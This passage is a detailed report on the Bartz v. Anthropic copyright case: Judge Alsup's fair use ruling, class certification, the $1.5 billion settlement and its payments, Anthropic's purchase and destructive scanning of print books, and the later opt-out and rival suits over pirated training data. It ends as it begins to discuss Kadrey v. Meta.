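# How the Anthropic authors settlement affected the way AI companies obtain training data

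## What the court ruled and what Anthropic agreed to

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright class action filed in August 2024 against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson accused the company of copying their books without permission, both to build a digital library and to train large language models, the systems that generate Claude's text. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that training on the books was lawful but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Two months later Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, the largest sum in any copyright class action. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

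### The law behind the case

American copyright law gives a book's copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce it. The main exception is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The decision depends heavily on whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it does something new with the work rather than just replacing it. Judges assess each use separately, so a copy can be lawful for one purpose and unlawful for another.

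Copyright owners who registered in time can claim statutory damages for each infringed work without proving a loss. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer reasonably believed the copying was legal. Five pirated copies of one novel lead to only one award, because damages are counted by work.

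In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. A judge must first certify the class, and the outcome then binds every member who does not opt out. Any settlement takes effect only if a judge finds it fair, reasonable and adequate.

### The fair use order of June 23, 2025

Alsup set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library (a site or file collection that offers copyrighted books without permission). In July 2022 the company added at least two million copies from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic knew that all three collections were pirated. From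 2024 it bought millions of print books and had contractors scan them. The company put pirated and purchased books into one central library, which it meant to keep "forever", and engineers picked selections from it for training.

Anthropic argued that all of this was a single use, training, and that the earlier steps only served it. Alsup disagreed and applied the four fair use factors separately to each kind of copy.

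| Factor | Copies used in training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Market effect | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup compared the models to a person who reads widely and then writes something new, and called training them on the books "quintessentially transformative". The authors replied that the models had memorized their books. Alsup accepted this for the sake of argument but still ruled against them on training, because Anthropic's software filtered the models' outputs before users saw them and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. He wrote that the case would have been different if it had.

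The authors also argued that machine-written books would flood the market and compete with theirs. Alsup likened this to complaining about schoolchildren being taught to write well. The authors then argued that training without payment would destroy an emerging market for training licenses. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. This is the most damaging passage in the order for anyone trying to sell licenses, because on Alsup's reasoning a company that has acquired a book lawfully needs no further permission to train on it.

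Alsup ruled that the scanning was fair use, but for a narrower reason than the one Anthropic offered. Anthropic had bought each print copy and was entitled to keep it. Each scan replaced one paper book, which the contractors then discarded, and there was no evidence that the files had left the company. Alsup assumed that the authors lost some sales of digital copies this way, but held that the law does not entitle them to charge more for a different format. The holding depends heavily on these facts, so a company that kept the paper copies or passed the scans to others could not automatically rely on it.

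Every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, so Alsup treated building the library as a separate use, in which each pirated copy replaced a purchase. Alsup also doubted, in passing, that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it was for sale, even if the company trained on it immediately and then deleted it. But the order does not rest on that view, so it does not decide the case of a developer that pirates books only for training and keeps nothing afterwards.

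No one had won damages yet, either. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a decision without trial, and Alsup denied it for the pirated library. A jury would still have had to hear the evidence on those copies and set the amount of damages. Alsup added that buying a book after pirating it would not cancel the liability, though it might reduce the award.

### Certification and the size of the risk

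Until July 2025, the known claimants were three writers with a handful of books between them. On July 17, Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) expanded the case by allowing the plaintiffs to represent the owners of books that Anthropic had taken from LibGen and PiLiMi. Alsup declined to certify a class for the scanned books. He also declined to certify one for Books3, because its files came with too little information to identify titles and authors reliably.

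The class was much smaller than the downloads. Some seven million files shrank to 482,460 works in several steps:

- Many files were duplicates. Anthropic's engineers had skipped the PiLiMi books they already held from LibGen, but several copies or editions of the same title remained, and each work could count only once.
- A book needed an ISBN, the standard number that publishers use, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. These numbers let the lawyers match a file to a title and an owner.
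- The owner had to have registered the book with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication, and also either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Early registration makes the certificate presumptively valid, and statutory damages depend on the second condition.

The plaintiffs also had to remove empty files and correct mislabeled ones. The registration requirement excluded many foreign books in particular. One objector estimated that more than two million foreign and unregistered works were left out, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. The owners of those works received nothing but kept their claims.

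Anthropic's potential damages can be calculated from the 482,460 works that remained on the Works List. They would have come to about $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, and about $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. If a jury had accepted that Anthropic reasonably believed its copying was fair use, damages could have been as low as $200 a work, or about $96 million. A judge could also have reduced an excessive verdict. But the evidence that Mann knew the libraries were pirated would have helped the plaintiffs prove willfulness. In July 2025, nobody yet had the final list. Anthropic's own brief had estimated damages from five million unique works, which would have come to $3.75 billion even at the $750 minimum.

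Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the certification. It complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). The timing supports the complaint, though Anthropic had reason to describe the pressure in strong terms because it wanted the certification reversed. It signed a term sheet on August 25, 39 days after certification and before the appeals court had acted on the petition. Anthropic had not settled when it won on training in June, before certification created the prospect of a trial on hundreds of thousands of books at once.

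### The terms

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest into a fund, and none of it returns to the company, however few owners claim a share. Divided among all the works on the list, the fund comes to about $3,100 per work before fees and costs, roughly four times the ordinary statutory minimum. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless it is legally required to keep them.

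In the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Alsup wrote that class members released claims about past "inputs", meaning the pirating and copying of the listed books up to the point where a model produces output. They kept all claims about outputs, including past ones, and all claims about Anthropic's conduct on or after August 25, 2025. The agreement doesn't license future training, so Anthropic must still rely on fair use if it trains a new model on a listed book.

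Other AI companies owe nothing under the agreement and get no protection from it. The fair use order does not bind them either. A district court's decision is not binding precedent, so other judges, including those in the same courthouse, may follow Alsup or disagree. A Ninth Circuit decision would have bound every federal district judge in the western states, but the settlement ended the case before the appeals court ruled on fair use or on the class.

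### Approval and appeals

After Alsup took inactive status, the case passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By mid-April, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. The court received 350 valid opt-out requests on time, covering 1,802 works, whose owners kept the right to sue separately. The judge also allowed two late requests.

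Class members and others filed 54 objections or comments, and Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection. Many wanted more books on the list. The judge answered that owners of unlisted books lose nothing, because they keep their claims. Others thought $3,000 was too little compared with a possible $150,000. The judge replied that the class might lose at trial and recover nothing, and that some courts have doubted whether enormous statutory awards to a large class are constitutional. This is a fair answer about what the claims were worth in 2025, but it barely addresses what a book is worth as training data.

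A few objectors asked for other kinds of remedies, such as a licensing scheme, a ban on training with scanned books or the deletion of Anthropic's models. Martínez-Olguín held that these went beyond the settlement, and cited Anthropic's statement that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on parts of those collections. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially.

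Class counsel first asked for $300 million, then lowered the request to $187.5 million, and received $101.6 million, nearly 6.8% of the fund. Firms that the court had not appointed as class counsel received nothing, and some of them appealed. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which had worked on the publishers' side, filed one notice of appeal, and Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard filed another. The publishers' lawyers worded theirs as an appeal of the whole judgment but said they would concentrate on fees, as Cader reported in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* (2026).

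Under the agreement, an appeal about fees alone does not delay the settlement, so authors would not have to wait for one to be resolved. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed on September 2, states that both appeals concerned only fees, that no class member or objector had appealed in time, and that the parties agreed the settlement had taken effect. If that report is right, the Ninth Circuit will not review Alsup's fair use ruling in this case.

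### The payments

Anthropic is paying in four installments. It paid $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval and $450 million on August 19, 2026, each with interest. The last $450 million was due on September 25, 2027, or within 30 days of a "qualifying funding event" if one came sooner.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 appears to have been such an event. On November 20, the writing-software company Entangled Text reported that the share offering had triggered the 30-day deadline (*Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026). That would bring the final payment forward by about nine months, to around December 20, 2026.

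Owners are also to receive their money in stages. By September, claimed works had risen to 449,731, about 93% of the list. Class Counsel expected to distribute roughly $2,204 per work in a first round and the rest after Anthropic's last deposit. Works whose co-owners disagree about the split must wait for a later round. The lawyers first promised payment by November 15, but they and Anthropic moved the expected date to the week of November 23 in a joint filing of October 23, according to PayAuthors' summary in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026).

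The money probably went out that week, but the evidence is weak. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, reported on November 28 that the first payments had begun to reach authors. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, run by the settlement's administrator, still listed the payments only as expected.

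## Removing pirated books and scanning purchased ones

Anthropic changed how it obtained books before the authors sued it in August 2024. By its own account, it removed the LibGen and PiLiMi books from its training data in 2022, and in 2024 it began buying and scanning print books. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. Much less is publicly known about other developers, although Amazon now also cuts up and scans printed books.

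### The halted training run

Anthropic described the 2022 removal while defending itself against Daniel Gilbert, a co-author of *Hacking World of Warcraft* who opted out of the settlement and sued on his own. In its first answer, filed on July 29, 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted downloading books from LibGen and PiLiMi but denied that it had ever built, or meant to build, a general-purpose library. It gave more detail in an amended filing on August 19, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026).

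Anthropic says it used the pirated books in research training runs from 2021 to late 2022. In October 2022, three months after downloading PiLiMi, it halted a training run, removed the data from both libraries and started over at a cost of about $5 million. The resulting model became Claude 1. Anthropic first released Claude to the public in March 2023.

This is Anthropic's statement, not a court finding, and the company has an interest in it because a developer that scrapped an expensive run to get rid of pirated text looks less like a willful infringer. The statement could also hurt Anthropic, because it suggests the company saw a problem with the books by October 2022. Alsup's fair use order partly supports the statement. He found that Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". But he criticized the company for resisting disclosure of which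 copies it had used in training. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then took it back in April 2025.

Anthropic removed the books from training but kept the files, so the 2022 decision did not protect it from the claim it later settled.

Anthropic says it also still uses some LibGen text as reference data in a filter that blocks outputs matching existing text. Such a filter needs a stored copy of a passage to recognize it. Alsup had ruled for Anthropic on training partly because its filtering software kept infringing text from reaching users. Neither side had raised the copies inside the filter, so he did not rule on them. If the filter already used LibGen text in 2025, Anthropic won that ruling partly because of a safeguard that depended on pirated books.

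Martínez-Olguín's approval order quotes Anthropic's statement that it kept LibGen and PiLiMi out of its commercial models. The statement does not mention Books3, although Alsup had found that Anthropic also trained some models on parts of it. This leaves open whether any commercial Claude model was trained on Books3.

### The duty to destroy the files

Paragraph 2.2 of the settlement agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files, and the copies derived from them, within 30 days after the judgment becomes final and to certify the destruction in writing. It exempts files that Anthropic is legally required to keep, such as evidence in another lawsuit.

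As worded, the clause covers downloaded files whether or not their titles are on the Works List, so Anthropic must also destroy books whose copyright owners received nothing from the fund, such as unregistered foreign works. It does not have to destroy its copy of Books3 or its scans of purchased books, and Martínez-Olguín refused requests to make it delete models too.

Class Counsel told the court that the settlement had taken effect by September 2, 2026, so the 30 days should have run out by early October. Whether Anthropic has certified the destruction is unclear. Even if it has, the exception for evidence could cover much of the material, because several other suits concern the same files:

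- In September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to give a group of music publishers the text and metadata of both datasets, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The publishers are suing over their own works, some of which appear in the pirated books.
- In Gilbert's case, the two sides may gather evidence through 2027, and motions that could decide the case without a trial are due on November 26 of that year, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge sets a schedule in an opt-out author's solo suit* (2026) reports.
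- Other authors who opted out want evidence on whether Anthropic uploaded pieces of their books while torrenting, which means downloading files in pieces from other users. On October 19, 2026, the company asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause that inquiry until he rules on its motions to dismiss, with a hearing set for December 17 (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026)).

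American courts generally require a company to keep evidence relevant to a pending suit, so Anthropic may have to hold at least some of the files until 2027 or later. This is inferred from the schedules of these cases, not from a ruling that the suits delay destruction.

The filter's reference text derives from LibGen, so the clause appears to cover it. A duty to preserve evidence would not obviously justify using that text in a working product. Anthropic described this use on August 19, before the deadline, and may have stopped since. Anthropic could replace much of the text with scans of books it bought. If the class representatives doubted Anthropic's compliance, they could go back to Martínez-Olguín, who kept the power to enforce the agreement.

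### Buying, cutting and scanning

Anthropic began looking for another source of books in February 2024, when it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. According to Alsup's order, his job was to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little as possible of what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog." That spring Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licenses and then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued. Turvey's team instead wrote to book distributors and retailers about buying print copies in bulk.

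Alsup's order revealed the outline of this program in June 2025. Many more details came out in January 2026, when the court unsealed many of the case's filings and the Washington Post reported on more than 4,000 pages of documents. Anthropic internally called the program Project Panama. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026), citing the Post, quotes an internal plan that described the program as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world". Destructive scanning means cutting the binding off a purchased book, scanning the pages and throwing away the paper. According to the plan, the company did not want the work to become known.

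The order and the unsealed filings together show how the program worked:

1. **Buying.** Employees considered approaching libraries and used bookstores, including the Strand in New York, which told the Post that it had sold Anthropic nothing. The company bought many of its books used, often in batches of tens of thousands. Its suppliers included two large used-book sellers, Better World Books and the British company World of Books.
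2. **Cutting.** Contractors stripped off the bindings and cut the pages to size. One vendor's proposal described a hydraulic cutting machine for the job.
3. **Scanning.** High-speed scanners turned each book into a PDF with page images and machine-readable text. Anthropic built its own catalog of the titles.
4. **Discarding.** The contractors got rid of the paper. The same proposal included a pickup by a recycling company.

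Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on the program within about a year. The exact cost and number of books remain secret because the parties blacked them out in the filings. A vendor that later worked with Anthropic proposed scanning between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

Scanning does not require destroying a book. According to TechSpot, Datamation Information Services, a vendor mentioned in the case, offers both destructive and non-destructive scanning, but cutting books apart is faster and cheaper. Discarding the paper also helped Anthropic in court, since Alsup allowed the scans partly because each one replaced a print copy. That gives other companies a legal reason to destroy the books they scan, though it cannot have been Anthropic's reason in 2024, before the ruling.

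Some of the purchases duplicated books that Anthropic had already pirated. The scans included all nine of the plaintiffs' books, and Anthropic says it later bought a print copy of Gilbert's book in a bulk order. Engineers used only a fraction of the scanned books for any one model, and Alsup described two models that Anthropic had trained on different selections.

This program began 16 months before the ruling, and Turvey was hired six months before the authors sued, so neither the ruling nor the suit can have caused it. Legal risk probably influenced it, though. Authors had been suing OpenAI since 2023, and Alsup found that Anthropic was reluctant to train on pirated books partly for legal reasons. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, told the Post that the switch to buying books "turned out to be a smart call". But Anthropic kept the pirated files while it was buying print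 copies, and it settled over those files.

### Reactions to the destroyed books

*Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models* (Edwards, 2025) reported the scanning two days after Alsup ruled. Documents unsealed in January 2026 caused more anger, partly because they showed that Anthropic had wanted to keep the program quiet. The literary website Lit Hub mocked the company for recycling its "eviscerated volumes".

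A second wave of criticism followed in July 2026, much of it about old and scarce books. Midlane (2026) wrote in *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them* that the biggest AI companies were buying antiquarian books in bulk. Anthropic told Tom's Guide that it buys from regular commercial markets and that none of its programs buys and destroys "rare or antiquarian" books (*Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI*).

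SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), a blog essay that is itself critical of the scanning, found almost no verifiable source for claims that companies were shredding the last copies of eighteenth-century texts. However, Anthropic did not deny destroying ordinary used books, and a book from a small 1980s print run can be hard to replace even if it doesn't count as antiquarian. If Anthropic's catalog of its purchases ever became public, it could show whether the company destroyed any scarce titles.

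Booksellers have mixed feelings. Midlane, citing the technology site 404 Media, quotes one who was glad to sell old stock but disliked seeing uncommon books pulped. Jessy Edwards (2026) reports in *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* that a New York dealer called the orders "a windfall" that had paid for two assistants and helped keep the business open.

### OpenAI, Meta and other developers

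OpenAI also deleted its LibGen books early. It has acknowledged downloading them, but told a court that it deleted the files before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, the Post reported. That was more than two and a half years before Alsup's ruling. The authors suing OpenAI in New York want to know why, because evidence that legal worries prompted the deletion could help them prove willful infringement. OpenAI first said that it had stopped using the data, and later argued that attorney-client privilege protected its reasons. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI contested the order. Because the dispute is about OpenAI's motives in 2022, it reveals little about where the company gets books now.

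Meta was turning to shadow libraries at about the time that Anthropic started buying printed books. According to court filings that the Post described, an internal email from December 2023 recorded approval to use LibGen for Llama 3, one of Meta's language models, after an "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. By April 2024 employees were moving to download LibGen and other shadow libraries. Some had objected, including an engineer who wrote in 2023 that torrenting from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". The authors suing Meta allege that its executives considered paying for books but chose to download them instead. These messages predate the ruling by more than a year, so they cannot show whether Meta changed its practices afterwards.

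The public evidence about several other developers consists mostly of accusations. In the *Cambronne v. Anthropic Amended Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that xAI, Perplexity, Apple and Nvidia also relied on pirated books. No account comparable to Anthropic's of the 2022 run is publicly known for these four companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have removed any pirated books or bought replacements.

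### Amazon and the unidentified buyers

Amazon is the clearest case of another developer scanning purchased books. Reporters at 404 Media hid a tracking device in a rare book that they expected an AI company to buy. The book, which was part of an anonymous order for 1,000 books according to FlowingData, ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Employees there said that all they do is receive huge shipments of printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. One bookseller said that the very large orders never included very rare books without an ISBN, and suspected that AI companies were working through the list of ISBNs. Publishers adopted ISBNs only around 1970, so a buyer who worked this way would miss most older books.

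It is not clear when Amazon's operation began. Alsup approved almost exactly this procedure in June 2025, and his ruling may have encouraged Amazon if it started after that. If it started earlier, Amazon chose the method before the ruling, as Anthropic had.

Many booksellers reported unusual orders in 2026 but often could not tell who was buying. Jessica DuPont, who runs Half Moon Books in New York's Hudson Valley, saw online orders rise from about three a day to dozens, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report. Other dealers told her about similar increases and suspected AI companies. According to SmarterArticles, Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian dealer in the Netherlands, thought a request for 3,001 titles was spam. It came from 2077AI, which describes itself as a nonprofit that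 builds open datasets, and most of the titles were academic books from 2020 and 2021. Fortune (2026) also noted reports of unusual bulk orders in Germany and Switzerland.

This surge came after the ruling, but it may have another cause. As AI-written text spreads, older printed books become more attractive because people wrote them. ISBNdb, which maintains a database of books, made that argument when it advertised bulk purchases of 1,000 to one million books for AI developers, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*.

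ISBNdb is also the most direct sign that the ruling influenced this market. TechSpot reports that ISBNdb cited Alsup's reasoning on scanning in its materials and argued that buying used books in bulk does not deprive creators of income. ISBNdb withdrew the offer on July 30, 2026, nine days after the first press report. It called the page "a test of market interest" and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book, according to 404 Media. ISBNdb evidently thought the ruling would help it sell to AI companies, but no buyer has publicly cited the ruling as its reason for buying.

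## New suits over pirated books

Copyright suits against AI companies became much more common after Anthropic settled. White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025) put the total at about 47 on June 30, 2025, a week after Alsup's fair use ruling. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's running *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) showed 51 on September 16, 2025, and 65 on December 5. The same site's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) showed 139 by August 31, 2026.

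These totals include suits over music, news and images, and they can rise when a judge splits one case into several. They also don't show why anyone sued. The content and timing of the claims are better evidence of what the ruling and the settlement changed.

### How the claims changed

Early suits by authors mostly challenged training and treated the pirated copies as part of the same wrong. After Alsup ruled that training was lawful but the pirated library was not, plaintiffs had good reason to separate the two claims. The table compares the original Bartz complaint with two from 2026, one by the academic publisher Cognella and one by Daniel Gilbert, the author suing Anthropic on his own.

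| Claim | Bartz (August 2024) | Cognella (May 2026) | Gilbert (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading pirated books | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping them in a central library | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Uploading them while torrenting | No | Yes | No |
| Removing copyright notices | No | Yes | No |
| Training on them | Yes | Yes | No |

The Bartz authors accused Anthropic of piracy before the later plaintiffs did. The "disputed" entry comes from a brief in another case, where Anthropic argues that the Bartz complaint never raised the central library or uploading as grounds for suing, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026). The company has a reason to read the complaint narrowly, because a class action pauses the time limit for suing only for the claims it includes. Its argument is weaker for the library than for uploading, since Alsup ruled on the library.

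Of the new plaintiffs, Gilbert separates his claims from training most clearly. Paragraph 12 of his *First Amended Complaint* (2026) states that he is suing over downloading and reproduction, "not for model training". He cites Alsup's orders throughout for the facts about the library. If his approach works, Anthropic cannot defend itself simply by showing that training is fair use.

Cognella kept the training claim but focused it on points that Alsup had left open or that another judge might see differently. Alsup had noted that the plaintiffs before him did not allege that infringing text had reached users. Cognella's *Complaint* (2026) cites a 2025 study in response, in which researchers extracted 92.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost word for word. The study is strong evidence that the model had memorized the book, but weaker evidence of harm to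 Cognella, because the researchers used repeated prompts designed to extract text and the book was not one of Cognella's. Cognella also makes two arguments that Alsup had rejected, that machine-written text will dilute the market for its textbooks and that scanning purchased books was itself illegal.

The uploading claim arises because torrenting software usually sends out pieces of a file while downloading the rest. Copyright owners have a separate right to control distribution, and a company that needs a book for training has no obvious need to give pieces of it to strangers. The authors suing Meta were already making this claim before Alsup ruled, so his order did not create it.

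### Carreyrou and the other writers

Six writers who had opted out of the settlement, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity in December 2025. They later added Apple and Nvidia. They accuse the companies of copying and storing pirated books for training, and seek up to $150,000 per work from each company.

The writers filed individual claims together instead of a class action. They argued that class settlements let AI companies dispose of valuable claims for "pennies on the dollar". According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm, had recruited authors for such suits, and the Bartz court made it change its advertising. The firm told authors they could receive up to $750,000 per work, which assumes the maximum award against each of five companies.

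In June 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts set this plan back by ruling that the writers could not sue six of the companies in one action, because they had not shown that the alleged copying arose from a common transaction or occurrence (Daily Journal's *Authors must pursue AI copyright claims separately, judge rules* (2026)). The six were Anthropic, Apple, Google, Nvidia, Perplexity and xAI, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. The claims against OpenAI had already moved to New York, where one judge is handling many suits against the company. The writers can still sue each developer, but they have to pay for several cases instead of one.

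The case against Anthropic continues as *Cambronne v. Anthropic*. PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reports that the two sides have agreed to private mediation by June 14, 2027. The agreement is little evidence of whether Anthropic wants to settle, because the court's rules require the parties to choose some form of dispute resolution.

### Who opted out and who was never on the list

The law firms that represent Carreyrou filed three more suits against Anthropic in May 2026. Cognella sued on May 4, Chicken Soup for the Soul on May 7, and the novelist R. O. Kwon with 33 other plaintiffs on May 15. Only owners of books on the Works List had to opt out of the settlement before they could sue.

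- **Kwon and her co-plaintiffs** are opt-outs. Kwon, Dreihann-Holenia and colleagues (2026), in *Complaint*, state that their works were on the list and that they left the settlement to sue.
- **Chicken Soup for the Soul** is probably an opt-out too. In a court notice, Anthropic (2026) described a plaintiff who had sued it and seven other companies on March 17 as another opt-out. ClaimsHero was telling authors at about that time that Chicken Soup had filed suit.
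- **Cognella** is harder to place. It bases its claim on public metadata showing its books in Books3, LibGen and other pirated collections, and mentions neither the Works List nor an opt-out. It owns thousands of copyrights, so it may have both listed and unlisted books.

PayAuthors groups all three with the opt-out suits, but that does not establish that Cognella opted out. If it did not, it can sue only over books that were not on the list.

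The settlement also gave authors who opted out useful evidence. Kwon and her co-plaintiffs cite their books' inclusion on the Works List as proof that Anthropic downloaded them. Gilbert also cites the list, along with a LibGen record showing that his book was in LibGen before June 2021. Before the list existed, an individual author would have had to get evidence of a download from Anthropic.

### The suit by about 100 authors

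The largest opt-out suit, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, is named after its lead plaintiff, Thomas William Shakespeare. About 100 authors, estates and publishers filed it on June 17, 2026, against Anthropic and two of its co-founders, Dario Amodei and Ben Mann. They allege that Mann personally handled the downloads, and that the defendants uploaded pieces of the books while torrenting them. EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026), a press release, put the number of works at nearly 500. By October the suit had 102 plaintiffs and covered 875 works.

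The plaintiffs want the maximum statutory damages, an injunction, and court-supervised destruction of the copies. They also seek up to $25,000 per violation under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. At $150,000 each, 875 works would bring about $131 million, compared with roughly $2.7 million before fees if all their owners had been paid under the settlement. That difference made opting out attractive, though the plaintiffs would have to prove willful infringement and persuade juries to award the maximum.

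Anthropic asked Judge Pitts to dismiss the suit. It says eight of the works were on the Works List but not on the court's list of opt-outs, so their owners gave up the claims. It also says another 67 works are registered to someone else. On uploading, it argues the plaintiffs have identified "no work, no recipient, and no completed transfer".

The three-year time limit is the most serious threat to the suit. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that Anthropic also raises it. If the three years began when Anthropic downloaded its LibGen books in June 2021, they ended two months before the Bartz authors sued, and a class action cannot revive an expired claim. The plaintiffs therefore need the discovery rule, under which the period begins when an owner learned, or should have learned, of the infringement. Anthropic says they address that rule in one sentence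 for all 875 works. A court might let them add detail, and Anthropic accepts that most of the claims could be amended.

The PiLiMi claims are less likely to be dismissed as too late. Anthropic downloaded those books in July 2022, so the limitations period still had almost a year to run when the Bartz suit began. Pitts is due to hear the motions to dismiss on December 17, 2026.

Even if the owners who opted out on time won the maximum award for all 1,802 of their works, Anthropic would owe them about $270 million, less than a fifth of what it agreed to pay in the settlement. Legal fees and awards under the other statute would add to that.

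### Gilbert and Anthropic's counterclaim

Gilbert's case involves one book but could produce an important ruling. He filed it in Massachusetts on May 26, 2026, and represents himself. He seeks enhanced statutory damages, an injunction and the destruction of Anthropic's copies. To avoid the time limit, he alleges that Anthropic copied his book again by backing up, moving and indexing its library after May 26, 2023, but he has not yet shown this.

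In its July 29 answer, Anthropic also asked the court to declare that any copying of the book was fair use, including the original download. It argued that it acquired books only to train its models, so acquiring them served the same purpose as the training. Alsup had rejected this argument, but the judge in Massachusetts is free to accept it.

Anthropic says it needs the declaration because otherwise Gilbert, or someone acting for other owners of the book, could sue again over training. The counterclaim partly defeats Gilbert's attempt to keep training out of the case. He has asked the judge to dismiss part of the counterclaim.

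The case could also end without a decision on fair use. Gilbert's publisher, Wiley, owns the copyright, and Gilbert is suing as an author entitled to royalties. Anthropic disputes his right to sue and says any award should cover only his share. There is no trial date, and PayAuthors reports that the last briefs on motions to decide the case without trial are due on January 31, 2028.

### Suits against other developers

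Authors had sued several other companies over pirated books before Anthropic settled:

| Company | First suit by authors over its own models | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2023 | Two years before the ruling |
| Meta | July 2023 | Nearly two years before |
| Nvidia | March 2024 | 15 months before |
| Microsoft | June 24, 2025 | One day after the ruling |
| Apple | September 5, 2025 | The day the settlement's terms became public |
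| Salesforce | October 2025 | After the settlement |

The first three suits could not have resulted from either event. The Microsoft suit is unlikely to have done so, because lawyers rarely draft a class action complaint overnight. The plaintiffs suing Apple may have known that Anthropic had agreed to settle, which the parties announced in late August, but they probably did not know the amount. Only the Salesforce suit was clearly filed after the amount became public, and that timing alone does not prove that the amount prompted it.

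The suits against OpenAI resemble Bartz most closely. Cognella alleges that an OpenAI employee downloaded LibGen in 2018 and that the company trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the books. In August 2025 the authors suing OpenAI were fighting its attempt to dismiss a claim based on its use of pirate sites. By contrast, the authors suing Nvidia, Apple and Salesforce relied heavily on Books3 in their original complaints, and Alsup had refused to certify a class for that collection. If other judges also refuse, those authors may struggle to put as much pressure on a developer as the Bartz class did.

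The ruling had its clearest effect on an older suit against Anthropic, which Universal Music and other music publishers had filed in October 2023 over song lyrics. On August 11, 2025, after Alsup's two orders but before the settlement, the publishers asked to add a piracy claim, saying they had only recently discovered that Anthropic had downloaded books containing their lyrics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Unlikely to Spur Wave of AI Copyright Deals* (2025) reports that Anthropic called the request a "bait and switch" because the publishers had earlier used the Bartz piracy claims to argue that the two cases were different.

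Judge Eumi Lee refused the request in October 2025. In January 2026 the publishers filed a separate suit over torrenting that covers more than 20,000 musical works. At the statutory maximum, damages would exceed $3 billion, twice the Bartz settlement. The suit is a far larger risk to Anthropic than all the opt-outs combined.

### How other judges have ruled

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same district. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he disagreed with Alsup on two points that matter to the newer suits.

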